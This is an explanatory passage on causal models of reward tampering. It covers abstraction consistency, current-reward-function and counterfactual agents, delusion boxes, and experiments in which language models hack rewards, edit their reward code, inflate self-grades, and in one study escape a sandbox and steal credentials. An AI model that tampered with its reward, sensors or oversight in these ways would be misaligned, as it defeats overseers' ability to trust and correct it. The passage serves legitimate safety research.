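A variable can be easy to measure but a poor choice for intervention. Researchers once treated total cholesterol in the blood as an important cause of heart disease, and assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher cholesterol led to more heart disease, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, attribute these conflicting results to the choice of variable. Total cholesterol is the sum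 of LDL, which on their account promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Two diets that raise the total by the same amount can therefore have opposite effects on heart disease if one raises LDL and the other raises HDL.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, call such cases "ambiguous manipulations", a term they take from Spirtes and Scheines, who had used the cholesterol example. Chalupka and colleagues add an example from a simulation of 100 neurons. An image that contains a horizontal bar makes some of the neurons fire in a joint pulse with probability 0.8, while vertical bars have no influence on the pulse. "Put a vertical bar in the image" is therefore ambiguous with respect to the pulse, whose probability is 0.8 if the chosen image also has a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't.

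The warehouse counter can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a camera replaces the light beam, and the counting program compares each image with the previous one and adds any new boxes to the register. The robot could write 10 to the register and leave the program alone, or it could hold a photograph of ten boxes in front of the lens so that the camera keeps sending the same image. Either way, the reading goes from 0 to 10. A human worker then packs three boxes.

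| How the reading reaches 10 | Boxes packed by then | Reading after three more boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The robot packs ten boxes (in a longer shift) | 10 | 13 |
| The robot writes 10 to the register | 0 | 13 |
| The robot shows the camera a photograph | 0 | 10 |

If the robot writes to the register, the camera still works and the program adds the three new boxes. If the robot uses the photograph, the program finds no change between images and adds nothing. "Set the reading to 10" therefore has no single effect on the later reading, because it doesn't specify what has happened to the camera. When the new boxes arrive, writing to the register earns three more points than using the photograph, so a model with one generic "tamper" option would get at least one of the rewards wrong.

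### The consistency condition

Rubenstein and colleagues turn the lesson of the cholesterol studies into a formal condition on pairs of models. Take a detailed model $L$ and an abstract model $H$ of the same system. A function $\tau$ translates each detailed state into an abstract one, for example a pattern of charges into "reading 10". Another function, $\omega$, translates each detailed intervention into an abstract one. The models are consistent if

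$$\tau\left(P_L^{\,i}\right) = P_H^{\,\omega(i)} \quad \text{for every allowed detailed intervention } i.$$

Here $P_L^{\,i}$ is the probability distribution over detailed states after intervention $i$, and $P_H^{\,\omega(i)}$ is the distribution over abstract states after the corresponding abstract intervention. There are two routes from a detailed intervention to an abstract result. One can work out the detailed consequences and then translate them, or translate the intervention and then work out the consequences in the abstract model. The condition requires both routes to end in the same place. (Each abstract intervention must also have at least one detailed counterpart, and extending a detailed intervention must not require undoing part of its abstract version.)

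In this formula, the encoding of the reward is part of $\tau$. It connects two models of the same machine and is not an arrow inside either model.

If two detailed interventions $i$ and $j$ amount to the same abstract intervention, so that $\omega(i) = \omega(j)$, the condition implies

$$\tau\left(P_L^{\,i}\right) = \tau\left(P_L^{\,j}\right).$$

For an abstract model to be consistent, interventions that set an abstract variable to the same value must have the same abstract effects. Suppose the abstract model of the warehouse contains only the first reading, $R_1$, and the reading after three more boxes, $R_2$. If the robot can only pack boxes or write to the register, $R_2 = R_1 + 3$ always holds and the model is consistent. If the robot can also show the photograph, the model is inconsistent, because writing 10 and showing the photograph both set $R_1$ to 10, but writing leads to $R_2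 = 13$ and the photograph leads to $R_2 = 10$. The abstract model can make only one prediction for $R_1 = 10$.

A different model, which uses a single variable for both the register's reading and the number of boxes packed, fails when the robot writes to the register. When that variable is ten, the truck leaves with thirteen boxes if the robot packed them, but with three if it wrote to the register. An abstract variable relies on certain relations among the parts it covers, and tampering breaks those relations.

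The same limit applies to leaving variables out. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that in a model without loops, a modeler can drop any variable that none of the allowed interventions touches, and the smaller model will still be consistent. The state of the camera can therefore stay out of the diagram while nobody interferes with the camera. They stress that their results depend on the set of allowed interventions and would not hold for a larger set, such as one that includes an agent's tampering.

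Their theorem on averages shows when variables can safely be replaced with their average. Suppose a warehouse has two conveyors with counts $W_1$ and $W_2$. If the reward is $W_1 + W_2$, averaging the counts loses nothing, because a box adds the same reward on either conveyor. If the reward is $W_1 + 2W_2$, an average of 5 could mean any reward from 10 to 20, so the effect of setting the average to 5 is ambiguous. Total cholesterol is a more extreme case because its two parts have opposite effects.

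Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that the condition is too easy to satisfy. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, and each model has one certain outcome, two unrelated models can each count as a consistent version of the other. A diagram of a reward channel that has been checked only against normal operation has therefore barely been tested. Beckers and Halpern's stricter definition requires the match to hold for every probability distribution over the background conditions, and lets $\tau$ alone determine which interventions correspond. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) answers part of the objection by requiring consistency regardless of the probabilities.

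Beckers and Halpern expect the most useful version of abstraction to be one in which the modeler sorts the detailed variables into separate groups and builds each abstract variable from its own group. They conjecture that, with some technical exceptions, any abstraction that allows every abstract intervention must have this form. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) returns to this conjecture. The requirement gives another reason why a voltage and the reward it encodes cannot be two variables, because both would be built from the same group of detailed variables.

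Overlapping variables can sometimes be useful. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels with two abstract variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so if all 5,000 in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half are too. The two counts can't be set independently, but a model is still consistent if it only ever sets both at once, to compatible values. This approach rarely suits the analysis of a reward channel, which aims to change one part of the channel and keep the rest as it was.

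### Making the relation a variable

The usual repair is to give the relation that tampering changes a variable of its own. In the camera example, let $C$ be 1 if the camera has a clear view and 0 if something blocks it. Then

$$R_2 = R_1 + 3C.$$

Writing to the register and the photograph both set $R_1$ to 10, but the photograph also changes $C$ from 1 to 0. They are now different abstract interventions and may have different effects, so the model is consistent again. With an arrow from the robot's action to $C$ and another from $C$ to the later reading, the path test identifies the camera specifically.

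$C$ also passes the tests that the signal failed. An engineer can measure it by looking at the lens and set it by covering or clearing the view, and any reading can occur with either value of $C$. It is a mechanism variable, like the counter's setting in the split model and the parameters of a reward function. A relation can be modeled with a mechanism variable when something in the machine, such as a lens, a program or a cable, maintains it and could stop doing so. The relation between a voltage and the number it encodes by definition does not qualify, because nothing in the machine maintains it.

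Halpern and Hitchcock similarly fix a model of a train that can reach a station by the left or the right track. Separate variables for "the train takes the left track" and "the train takes the right track" are not independent, because a train can't be on both. They suggest using variables for whether each track is blocked, since all four combinations can occur.

Halpern (2018), *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, uses the same remedy to resolve several disputes about what caused a particular event. For each of five puzzling examples, Halpern finds a second story that fits the simple model equally well but calls for a different verdict. In four of them, the best way to tell the stories apart is to add variables that capture how the cause brings about its effect. In a familiar case of this kind, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. A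 model that records only the throws treats the two children alike, so it needs added variables for whose rock hits the bottle to distinguish them.

Each variable added to a model could overturn the previous verdict about what caused what. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that new variables along an existing path usually leave such verdicts unchanged, and that problems arise when an addition creates a new path. A node for the cable between the register and the learner is harmless if the robot can't reach the cable. If the robot can, adding the node also adds a new arrow, which may change the analysis. Halpern proves that verdicts about whether one event caused another can flip back and forth without end as variables are added, even when every addition preserves all the earlier relations. If the analysis disregards abnormal circumstances, they flip at most once, from "cause" to "not a cause".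 This limit is of little use here because tampering is an abnormal circumstance that the analyst cannot disregard.

Another repair, suggested by Chalupka and colleagues' work on multi-level systems, is to redraw the variable's values so that detailed states are grouped together only if they have the same effects. "10 with a clear view" and "10 with a blocked view" then become different values, while registers that hold 10 at slightly different temperatures share a value. The result is the coarsest description that loses no causal information. But like any merged variable, it hides which part the robot would interfere with, so a separate variable for the relation is usually better for analyzing tampering.

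Neither repair is complete. $C$ covers a blocked lens, but not a mirror that shows the camera another conveyor or a program that delays the images. Rubenstein and colleagues raise the possibility of accepting approximate consistency, since a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be preferable to an exact one with many. That is sensible if the exceptions are rare and accidental. But an agent that maximizes the reading looks for exceptions that raise it, so a model that is accurate on average could still be wrong about the actions the agent chooses.

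### Whether variables depend on the available actions

All of this assumes that a system has a definite causal structure that a model can get right or wrong. Janzing and Garrido Mejia doubt that assumption for coarse variables. In one of their toy systems, $Y_1$ copies $X_1$ and $X_2$ copies $Y_2$. Let $\bar{X}$ and $\bar{Y}$ be the averages of the two $X$ variables and the two $Y$ variables. Someone who can change only $X_1$ and $Y_1$ finds that $\bar{X}$ influences $\bar{Y}$ and not the reverse. Someone who can change only $X_2$ and $Y_2$ finds the opposite. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that even the direction of causation depends on which actions are available, not only on the system.

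They therefore derive the causal arrows from a set of basic actions. By their definition, $X$ causes $Y$ if every available action either changes $X$ while preserving the relation between $X$ and $Y$, or preserves $X$ while changing that relation. In their example of a rabbit hutch, the direction of causation depends on the food supply. When food is plentiful, adding rabbits raises the total amount eaten but not the amount per rabbit, while an appetizer raises both, so consumption per rabbit causes total consumption. When food is short, adding rabbits lowers the amount per rabbit but not the total, while extra food raises both, so total consumption causes consumption per rabbit.

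Under this definition, the boxes count as a cause of the reading partly because the robot can tamper with the counter. Packing changes the boxes and preserves their relation to the reading, while overwriting the counter changes that relation and leaves the boxes as they were. If the robot could only pack, the number of boxes and the reading would always change together, and none of its actions would show which depended on the other. Janzing and Garrido Mejia make the same point about a physical quantity and a precise instrument that measures it. People seldom distinguish the two, and the distinction starts to matter only when some action can change one without the other.

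Janzing and Garrido Mejia's view seems too strong for hardware. The circuit that lets a program write to the register existed before the robot could use it, and an engineer with the wiring plan could have drawn the arrow. The two researchers accept that inspecting a technical device can often show which variable an action changes, though they doubt that tracing the effects of an action is any easier than tracing the effects of one variable on another. Their view is more persuasive for quantities that no wiring plan shows, such as consumer confidence, which averages many people's beliefs.

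Both views imply that a diagram can become outdated while the reward channel stays the same. Suppose the first version of the robot can only pack boxes. A modeler can merge the boxes and the reading into one variable without error. A software update then lets the robot write to the register, so the boxes and the reading have to be separate variables. Later the robot gets a gripper that can hold a photograph in front of the camera, and the diagram needs a variable for the camera's view. The register, the counting program and the camera are unchanged, but each new ability adds an intervention for which the old diagram was never consistent.

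A cautious modeler could go further than Everitt and Hutter advise and draw variables for everything the hardware would let someone change, even if the agent cannot change it yet. The diagram would be larger, but it would also cover technicians, intruders and faulty parts, which can break the same relations. Listing all these variables might be manageable for a robot with a fixed body in a known building. An agent that writes and runs its own programs can create new actions while running, so its modeler may never have a complete list of interventions to check the diagram against.

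## Treating the reward function as something the agent can change

The split between the packed boxes and the counter's setting applies to any reward function that an agent can change. Everitt and colleagues used it to compare several agent designs in which the agent gains nothing by changing its reward function.

### The model and its gridworld

As before, $\Theta_t$ is the scoring rule in force at step $t$ and $\Theta_*$ is the intended rule, so the observed and intended rewards are

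$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t), \qquad R_t^* = R(S_t; \Theta_*).$$

Changes to $\Theta_t$ carry over from one step to the next, along paths such as $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3$, so tampering once can increase the agent's reward at every later step.

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, $\Theta_t$ has one part for each kind of object, set to −1 or +1:

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

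The reward per step then depends on the rule in force and on what the agent has pushed into the goal area:

| Rule in force | One diamond | One rock | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial settings | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the user's correction | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| After the agent flips the diamond setting | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The user's correction installs the intended rule, so the middle row also gives the intended reward. An ordinary reward maximizer reaches the settings in the bottom row by stepping once on the diamond tile, and it keeps them by avoiding the user. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it receives 2 points per step, although the intended reward is 0. Avoiding the user is tampering, just as flipping the tile is, because the designer was relying on the agent and the user to meet.

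### Scoring the future with the present rule

A designer could try to isolate or encrypt the reward function, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defenses. Their remedies leave the reward function modifiable and change the agent's objective instead. Each design specifies how to score the future states that a plan would produce.

| Agent | Rule that scores the future state $S_t$ | Behavior in the gridworld |
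|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximizer | $\Theta_t$, the rule in force at that time | Flips a setting, avoids the user, gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Current-reward-function agent that plans for later changes | $\Theta_k$, the rule in force now | Avoids the tiles and the user, gathers rocks |
| Current-reward-function agent that ignores later changes | $\Theta_k$, the rule in force now | Leaves the tiles alone, passes the user, gathers diamonds |
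| Direct learner | $\Theta_*$, inferred from the user's data | Goes to the user first, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual agent | $\tilde\Theta_t$, the rule that a fixed safe policy would have led to | Gathers diamonds |

A designer can state these objectives only after the split, because they require holding the rule fixed while the boxes change, and the merged model has no separate variable for the rule.

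Current-reward-function optimization goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. At step $k$, the agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores all of those states with the rule in force now. The objective changes from

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad \text{to} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

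This removes the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, because $\Theta_2$ no longer enters the score. The agent might do better under a different $\Theta_1$, but $\Theta_1$ was set before it acted. The warehouse robot's present rule is "count the packed boxes", under which packing earns 8 and a shift spent overwriting earns 0. The robot therefore packs, whatever the counter would read after an overwrite.

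The design requires query access to the reward function, meaning the agent can find out what reward the function would give an imagined state. An ordinary reinforcement learner receives rewards only for states it has reached.

The new objective also changes whenever the rule changes. An agent might push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency (TI) and distinguish "TI-considering" agents, which account for it when planning, from "TI-ignoring" agents, which don't.

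A TI-considering agent models its later self as a separate agent that will pursue whatever rule is then in force, and it works backward from the last step to find the best plan. Modeling its later self this way adds a longer path, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, on which the rule matters because it steers the agent's next action. The agent does best on this path by keeping the rule unchanged, so that its later self keeps pursuing the present goal. In the gridworld, the agent leaves the tiles alone but also avoids the user, so it protects the rule even when the rule is faulty.

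A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present rule would govern all its later actions, although each action will follow the rule in force at the time. Its diagram has no path from $\Theta_2$ to the score, so the agent has no reason to change the rule or protect it. In the gridworld, it sets out to gather rocks, passes the user next to its starting square, and gathers diamonds after the correction. This good result depends partly on the layout, because the agent doesn't seek the user out and might gather rocks to the end if the user stood in a far corner.

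An agent with no reason to protect its reward function might also damage it by accident. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a 2016 paper by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter that found a similar pattern in agents able to modify themselves. Agents that judged the future by their present goal were safe, while agents that overlooked the effects of self-modification were at risk because they were indifferent to it.

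Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether protection against accidents or openness to correction matters more. Openness to correction seems the better default early on, when the first version of the rule is likely to contain mistakes. A designer may make this choice without noticing, by picking a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent goes on to take, may naturally be TI-considering. Q-learning, which assumes the best available action at each later step, may naturally be TI-ignoring.

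In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested current-reward-function optimization in a grid modeled on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where the rules are words on the floor that the player can push around. The initial rule rewarded diamonds, but the grid held more rocks, so the plan that gave the most reward was to push the reward word first and then collect rocks. An ordinary agent quickly learned to do this. A current-reward-function agent left the word alone and received less reward, but did much better at collecting diamonds.

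Their agent learned separate estimates of future success for rocks and for diamonds, and followed the one that matched the current rule. This works when the possible rules are few and known in advance. It is less clear how it would work for a language model, whose reward may come from a long grading program and whose training strengthens whatever behavior that program scored highly. The three researchers expected algorithms without an explicit model of the world to be harder to convert.

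### Learning the intended reward

A TI-ignoring agent doesn't foresee corrections to its reward function, so it can't prepare for them. Direct learning and the counterfactual reward function let an agent anticipate corrections without resisting them. Both treat the reward function as the output of a learning process and are meant to keep the expected output the same whatever the agent does. Armstrong and colleagues (2020) call such processes "uninfluenceable".

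In direct learning, the agent maximizes $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_*)$ without knowing the user's intended rule $\Theta_*$. It starts with a probability for each possible rule and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it receives data $D_t$ from the user. The diagram no longer contains the implemented rule $\Theta_t$ or any path through it, and no action can change $\Theta_*$. The agent can still affect the data, along the path $A_1 \to D_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$. Since that path runs through its own later action, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative.

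Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks, and has time to put one object in the goal area. If it guesses, its expected reward per step is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0$. If it first gets a reliable answer from the user, its expected reward is 1, so it goes to the user as soon as it can. Forging an answer gains nothing, because an answer the agent wrote itself leaves both probabilities at one half.

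This result relies on the agent's model of where the data come from. The agent never observes $\Theta_*$, so it cannot learn from experience how reliable the data are, and the designer has to specify this. If a designer forgot about forgery and built in the assumption that every answer is 90 percent reliable, the agent would expect $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ from an answer it had written itself, as much as from asking the user. One proposal derives reliability from the assumption that users act more or less rationally in pursuit of the task, but Everitt and colleagues point out that data the agent has tampered with need not fit that assumption.

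A poor model can also cause the opposite mistake, where the agent judges a genuine correction uninformative and ignores it. Even with a good model, the agent may cause harm in seeking information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user.

They also warn against a tempting shortcut in the code, which is to compute the best guess about $\Theta_*$ from the data so far and score all imagined futures by that guess. In the example above, visiting the user first would then score 0, the same as guessing, so the agent would have no reason to ask. The shortcut produces a TI-ignoring agent. A correct direct learner has to work out what it would have learned in each imagined future.

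The counterfactual reward function depends on a fixed safe policy, which the designer chooses so that it has little influence on the user. The agent maximizes

$$\sum_{t} R(S_t; \tilde\Theta_t),$$

where $\tilde\Theta_t$ is the rule that would have been in force at step $t$ if the agent had followed the safe policy from the start. The states are the ones the agent really brings about, and only the rule is hypothetical. This removes the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, since nothing the agent does can change what would have happened under another policy. Suppose the safe policy in the gridworld is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has already learned how the user makes corrections can work out that the rule would have come to reward diamonds, and it gathers diamonds. Its remaining incentive is to make the actual reward function more informative about the hypothetical one.

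With this design, nobody has to specify by hand how reliable the data is, provided that the agent can learn how corrections arise and that they arise in the same way in the actual and hypothetical courses of events. The design works poorly when a correction is a response to the agent's own behavior. Suppose the warehouse robot's safe policy is to wait at its dock. One day it packs a new kind of box that the counter registers twice, and a technician fixes the counter. Nobody would have noticed the fault if the robot had waited, so the robot keeps valuing each box of that kind at two points.

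Both forms of learning can require a lot of computation. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining them with the TI-ignoring design, so that the agent learns the intended reward but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace it with a fixed rule, and the agent has no reason to resist.

### Three missing arrows

These results hold only if certain arrows are correctly left out of the diagram. Everitt and colleagues state these omissions as three assumptions. In the table, $R_t^k$ is the score for step $t$ under the rule from step $k$.

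| Assumption | Missing arrow | How it could fail in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function is private | $\Theta_t \to S_{t'}$ | Someone else acts on what the counter shows |
| It is uninformative about what will happen | $\Theta_* \to S_t$ | The manager's wishes determine both the counter's setting and tomorrow's deliveries |
| It is state-based | $\Theta_t \to R_t^k$ for $k \neq t$ | The present rule gives a bonus for having a certain setting later |

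When all three assumptions hold, a TI-considering agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it, unless the function is informative. In that case, the agent may also provoke a correction to learn from it. For example, a robot might have its counter reset to find out which boxes are coming. A TI-ignoring agent needs only the private and state-based assumptions, because it plans as if it will never see the later rules. The counterfactual agent needs all three assumptions, and the direct learner needs similar ones about the user's data.

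The privacy assumption is easy to break. Suppose a dispatcher checks the warehouse counters during each shift and sends a helper to any station whose counter reads 10 or more. The helper packs nine boxes. The robot can pack only eight in a shift, so it never gets help through packing alone.

| Action | Counter reads | Packed by the robot | Packed by the helper | Score under "count the packed boxes" |
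|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Overwrite the counter | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Overwriting now beats packing by 9 to 8 even under the present reward function. The gain runs along a path through the world outside the robot:

> action → counter setting → counter reading → dispatcher → boxes packed → reward

Neither form of current-reward-function optimization prevents this. The present rule rewards packed boxes, and a false reading now gets the robot more of them. Since the boxes are real, the intended reward, as the designers wrote it down, also rises to 9. The harm falls on the station that lost its helper and on anyone else who relies on the counter. Giving the dispatcher a separate count that the robot can't change would make the setting private again, and packing would then score 8, compared with 0 for falsifying the reading.

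Everitt and colleagues mention that privacy can also fail because an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* describes a similar possibility for models that grade their own work. Even after developers stop using the grades as rewards, the grades may affect how much people trust the model, whether it is deployed and which data is selected for later training. A model that understood this could inflate its grades to influence those outcomes.

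The remedies also depend on which parts of the machine the modeler assigns to $\Theta$. Suppose an engineer defines the robot's reward function as "report what the register holds" and treats the register's contents as part of the state. Writing 10 into the register then changes the state but not the reward function, so the robot's current reward function gives overwriting a score of 10, compared with 8 for packing. Current-reward-function optimization therefore protects only what the modeler has included in the reward function. Everitt and colleagues classify this kind of interference with what the function reads, which also includes fake observations, as a separate problem with its own remedies.

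### Agents that can refill their own reward signal

The theory concerns agents that plan well. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested what proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, does when it can reach an internal reward signal but has little to gain from it. In the main task, DoorKey, an agent in a small grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earns close to 1 point if it succeeds quickly and nothing if it fails.

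Metoyer added a second reward modeled on hunger. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The overall drive $D_t$ is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the agent earns the amount by which the drive falls. Over a whole episode, the intermediate terms cancel:

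$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \leq 0.75.$$

The limit is $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$, the drive at the start, however the agent behaves. Some agents also had an action that reset all their needs to zero. Everitt and colleagues would call this tampering with the input of the reward function, because it changes the needs but not the function itself.

An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer calculated that, on 200 sampled layouts, a run could earn at least 1.462 by using the reset once or twice and also reaching the goal. An analysis based on optimal behavior would therefore predict that the agent tampers slightly and solves the task.

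The PPO agents did much worse than that. With the reset available, 2 of 80 training runs solved DoorKey, compared with 71 of 80 matching runs without it. In a second task, which involved a key, a locked door and a ball, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with the reset and 20 of 20 without it. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 percent of episodes near the end of training. For one DoorKey configuration, with 20 runs in each condition, the results were as follows:

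| Rewards and actions available | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 |
| Task reward and needs, no reset | 20 |
| Free reset | 1 |
| Reset costing 0.01 | 3 |
| Reset costing 0.1 | 20 |
| Reset costing 1 | 20 |

The agents' choices stayed close to random overall, and they had not become fixated on the reset. Across the four DoorKey settings, the typical rate of reset use ranged from 6 to 27 percent of steps, compared with 14 percent for an agent choosing at random among its seven actions. The agents picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task, which is a safer reading than that it learned to tamper.

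One likely cause is that opening the door after a reset relieves almost no need, so the agent gets almost no reward and loses a useful hint. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no needs still solved the task in 11 of 20 runs.

Metoyer registered predictions before each round of experiments but calculated what the best runs could earn only afterward. Of the 23 hypotheses, 9 failed, including one that agents would keep tampering despite a penalty of 0.1. The agents were small networks trained from scratch in two grids, so the numbers may not carry over to larger systems. Still, the results show a gap in incentive analysis. On a simplified grid with the same rate of need growth as in the table, the best possible use of the reset was worth only 0.012 points, yet access to it ruined learning. A modeler who dismissed the path through the needs because it could add so little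 reward would have missed the main effect.

A model can tamper with its reward and still do the task. In the self-grading experiment, where the grade a model gave itself was its reward, Mistral-7B inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got about 75 percent of the answers right.

### Language models in gridworlds

A gap between observed and intended reward is not by itself evidence of tampering. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with nine established safety gridworlds, converted into text so that language models could play them. No action in these worlds edits the reward function. Çağatan and Zhao recorded both the observed reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted.

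The first tests ran four models without further training, for 100 episodes each. The prompts showed the grid and the available actions but not the goal. In one world, a shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, with an average observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4.

They then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. Before training, these models scored near the bottom on both measures, so training produced the gap that later appeared between the two. In a boat-racing world, the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow tile that gave points. The two largest reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, although completing laps would have earned about 50 in observed reward. As in Metoyer's experiments,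 the models settled on a habit that scored poorly even on the observed reward. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence, saying that they found a nearby source of reward at once and stopped exploring. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the outcome in the supervisor world but did not prevent it.

A model that doesn't know the goal is arguably not hacking anything, so Çağatan and Zhao tested the effect of telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct, one of the four larger models, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, while a version of the model trained to reason at length reached 48 without any instruction. Missing instructions thus explain a good part of Qwen3-235B-Instruct's failure, but not all of it.

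High hidden scores can also be misleading. In a world that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, the reasoning model scored very well because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it. Like the TI-ignoring agent that happens to pass the user, it accepted an intervention for reasons unrelated to the intervention's purpose.

### Language models that can edit their reward code

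*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues tested whether language models would rewrite the code that computed their reward. Denison's team trained models on a series of environments that offered increasingly serious opportunities for gaming, then gave them access to their own reward function in an environment they had not seen in training. The models rewrote it in fewer than 1 percent of cases, but they had never been trained to do so, and neither retraining them not to game the earlier environments nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behavior.

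Uuk and colleagues consider this weak evidence that models would do the same in ordinary use, because the training sequence was artificial. But the experiment does show that a model can carry a habit of reward gaming into reward tampering. An analyst who examined only the final environment would know that editing the code raised the reward, but could not tell from the diagram that the earlier training had made a model more likely to try it.

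Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used more realistic training in a later experiment, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. To see what might happen if a developer made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking, they trained a model the size of Anthropic's large Opus models on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. The resulting model was willing to tamper with its own reward function. In simulated tests, it also broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. Its written reasoning during such acts showed a strong concern with satisfying the grader or getting a high score.

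When no grader was apparent and misbehavior would not raise its score, the model seemed aligned. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current episode. In this respect, it resembles the ordinary reward maximizer in the gridworld, which tampers because it will receive reward under the altered rule, more than the TI-considering agent, which protects its current rule. The researchers emphasize that this behavior also makes such a model hard to detect with standard behavioral tests.

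Developers try to prevent reward hacking in the models they release, and those efforts may be working. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. However, cheating includes more than editing a reward function, so a lower overall rate does not establish how often these models would change their reward code if they could reach it.

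## Treating the sensors as something the agent can change

An agent that doesn't change its reward function can still raise its reward by giving that function false information. Current-reward-function optimization doesn't prevent this. If the warehouse robot's current rule is "count the boxes in the camera's image", a photograph of ten boxes placed in front of the camera scores 10 under that rule.

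### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), split the environment in two to model an agent that can change its sensors. An inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, and a "delusion box" converts it into the observation $o_t$ that the agent receives. The agent's action consists of an ordinary action in the inner environment and a program $d_t$ for the box to run, so that $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$. The box passes observations through unchanged until the agent reprograms it.

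Ring and Orseau compare four agents based on AIXI, which differ mainly in what they maximize:

| Agent | What it maximizes | Uses the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Reward, which arrives with its observations | Yes | The box can set the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal seeker | Early achievement of a goal defined by its observations | Yes | The box can produce those observations sooner |
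| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes | The box can make every observation predictable |
| Knowledge seeker | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently | Output it programmed itself teaches it little |

The reinforcement learner doesn't know at first whether a delusion box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to one, and let $\bar r < 1$ be the average reward it expects from honest work if there is one. Using the box earns at least $P$ per step on average. Honest work earns at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, even if it would earn the maximum in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

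$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.8, this threshold is about 0.83. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to become that confident. They present their results as arguments, not full proofs.

The reinforcement learner can alter its reward without changing its other observations, so it still receives accurate information about the world. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their observations, so they lose that information. In another model, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simple case, the best reinforcement learner with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Its reward is already at the maximum, and only a change to its code could lower it.

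The knowledge seeker avoids constant self-deception, but it is no substitute for a warehouse robot, because it has no particular interest in packing boxes.

### A variable for what the sensor reveals

Everitt and colleagues express the same problem in a causal influence diagram. Neither the agent nor the reward function sees the state $S_t$ directly. In the basic version both receive the same observation,

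$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t),$$

and the reward depends on the history of observations and actions. The mechanism variable $\Theta^O_t$ stands for the relation between the observation and the features of the world that matter to the task. The agent may gain by changing it, along the path $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$.

Some changes to this relation are harmless. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the relation changes whenever the agent turns its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it takes the relation outside the range the designer intended. A robot that wipes dust off its sensor is not tampering as long as that range includes clean sensors, although it would be at fault under Majha and colleagues' definition.

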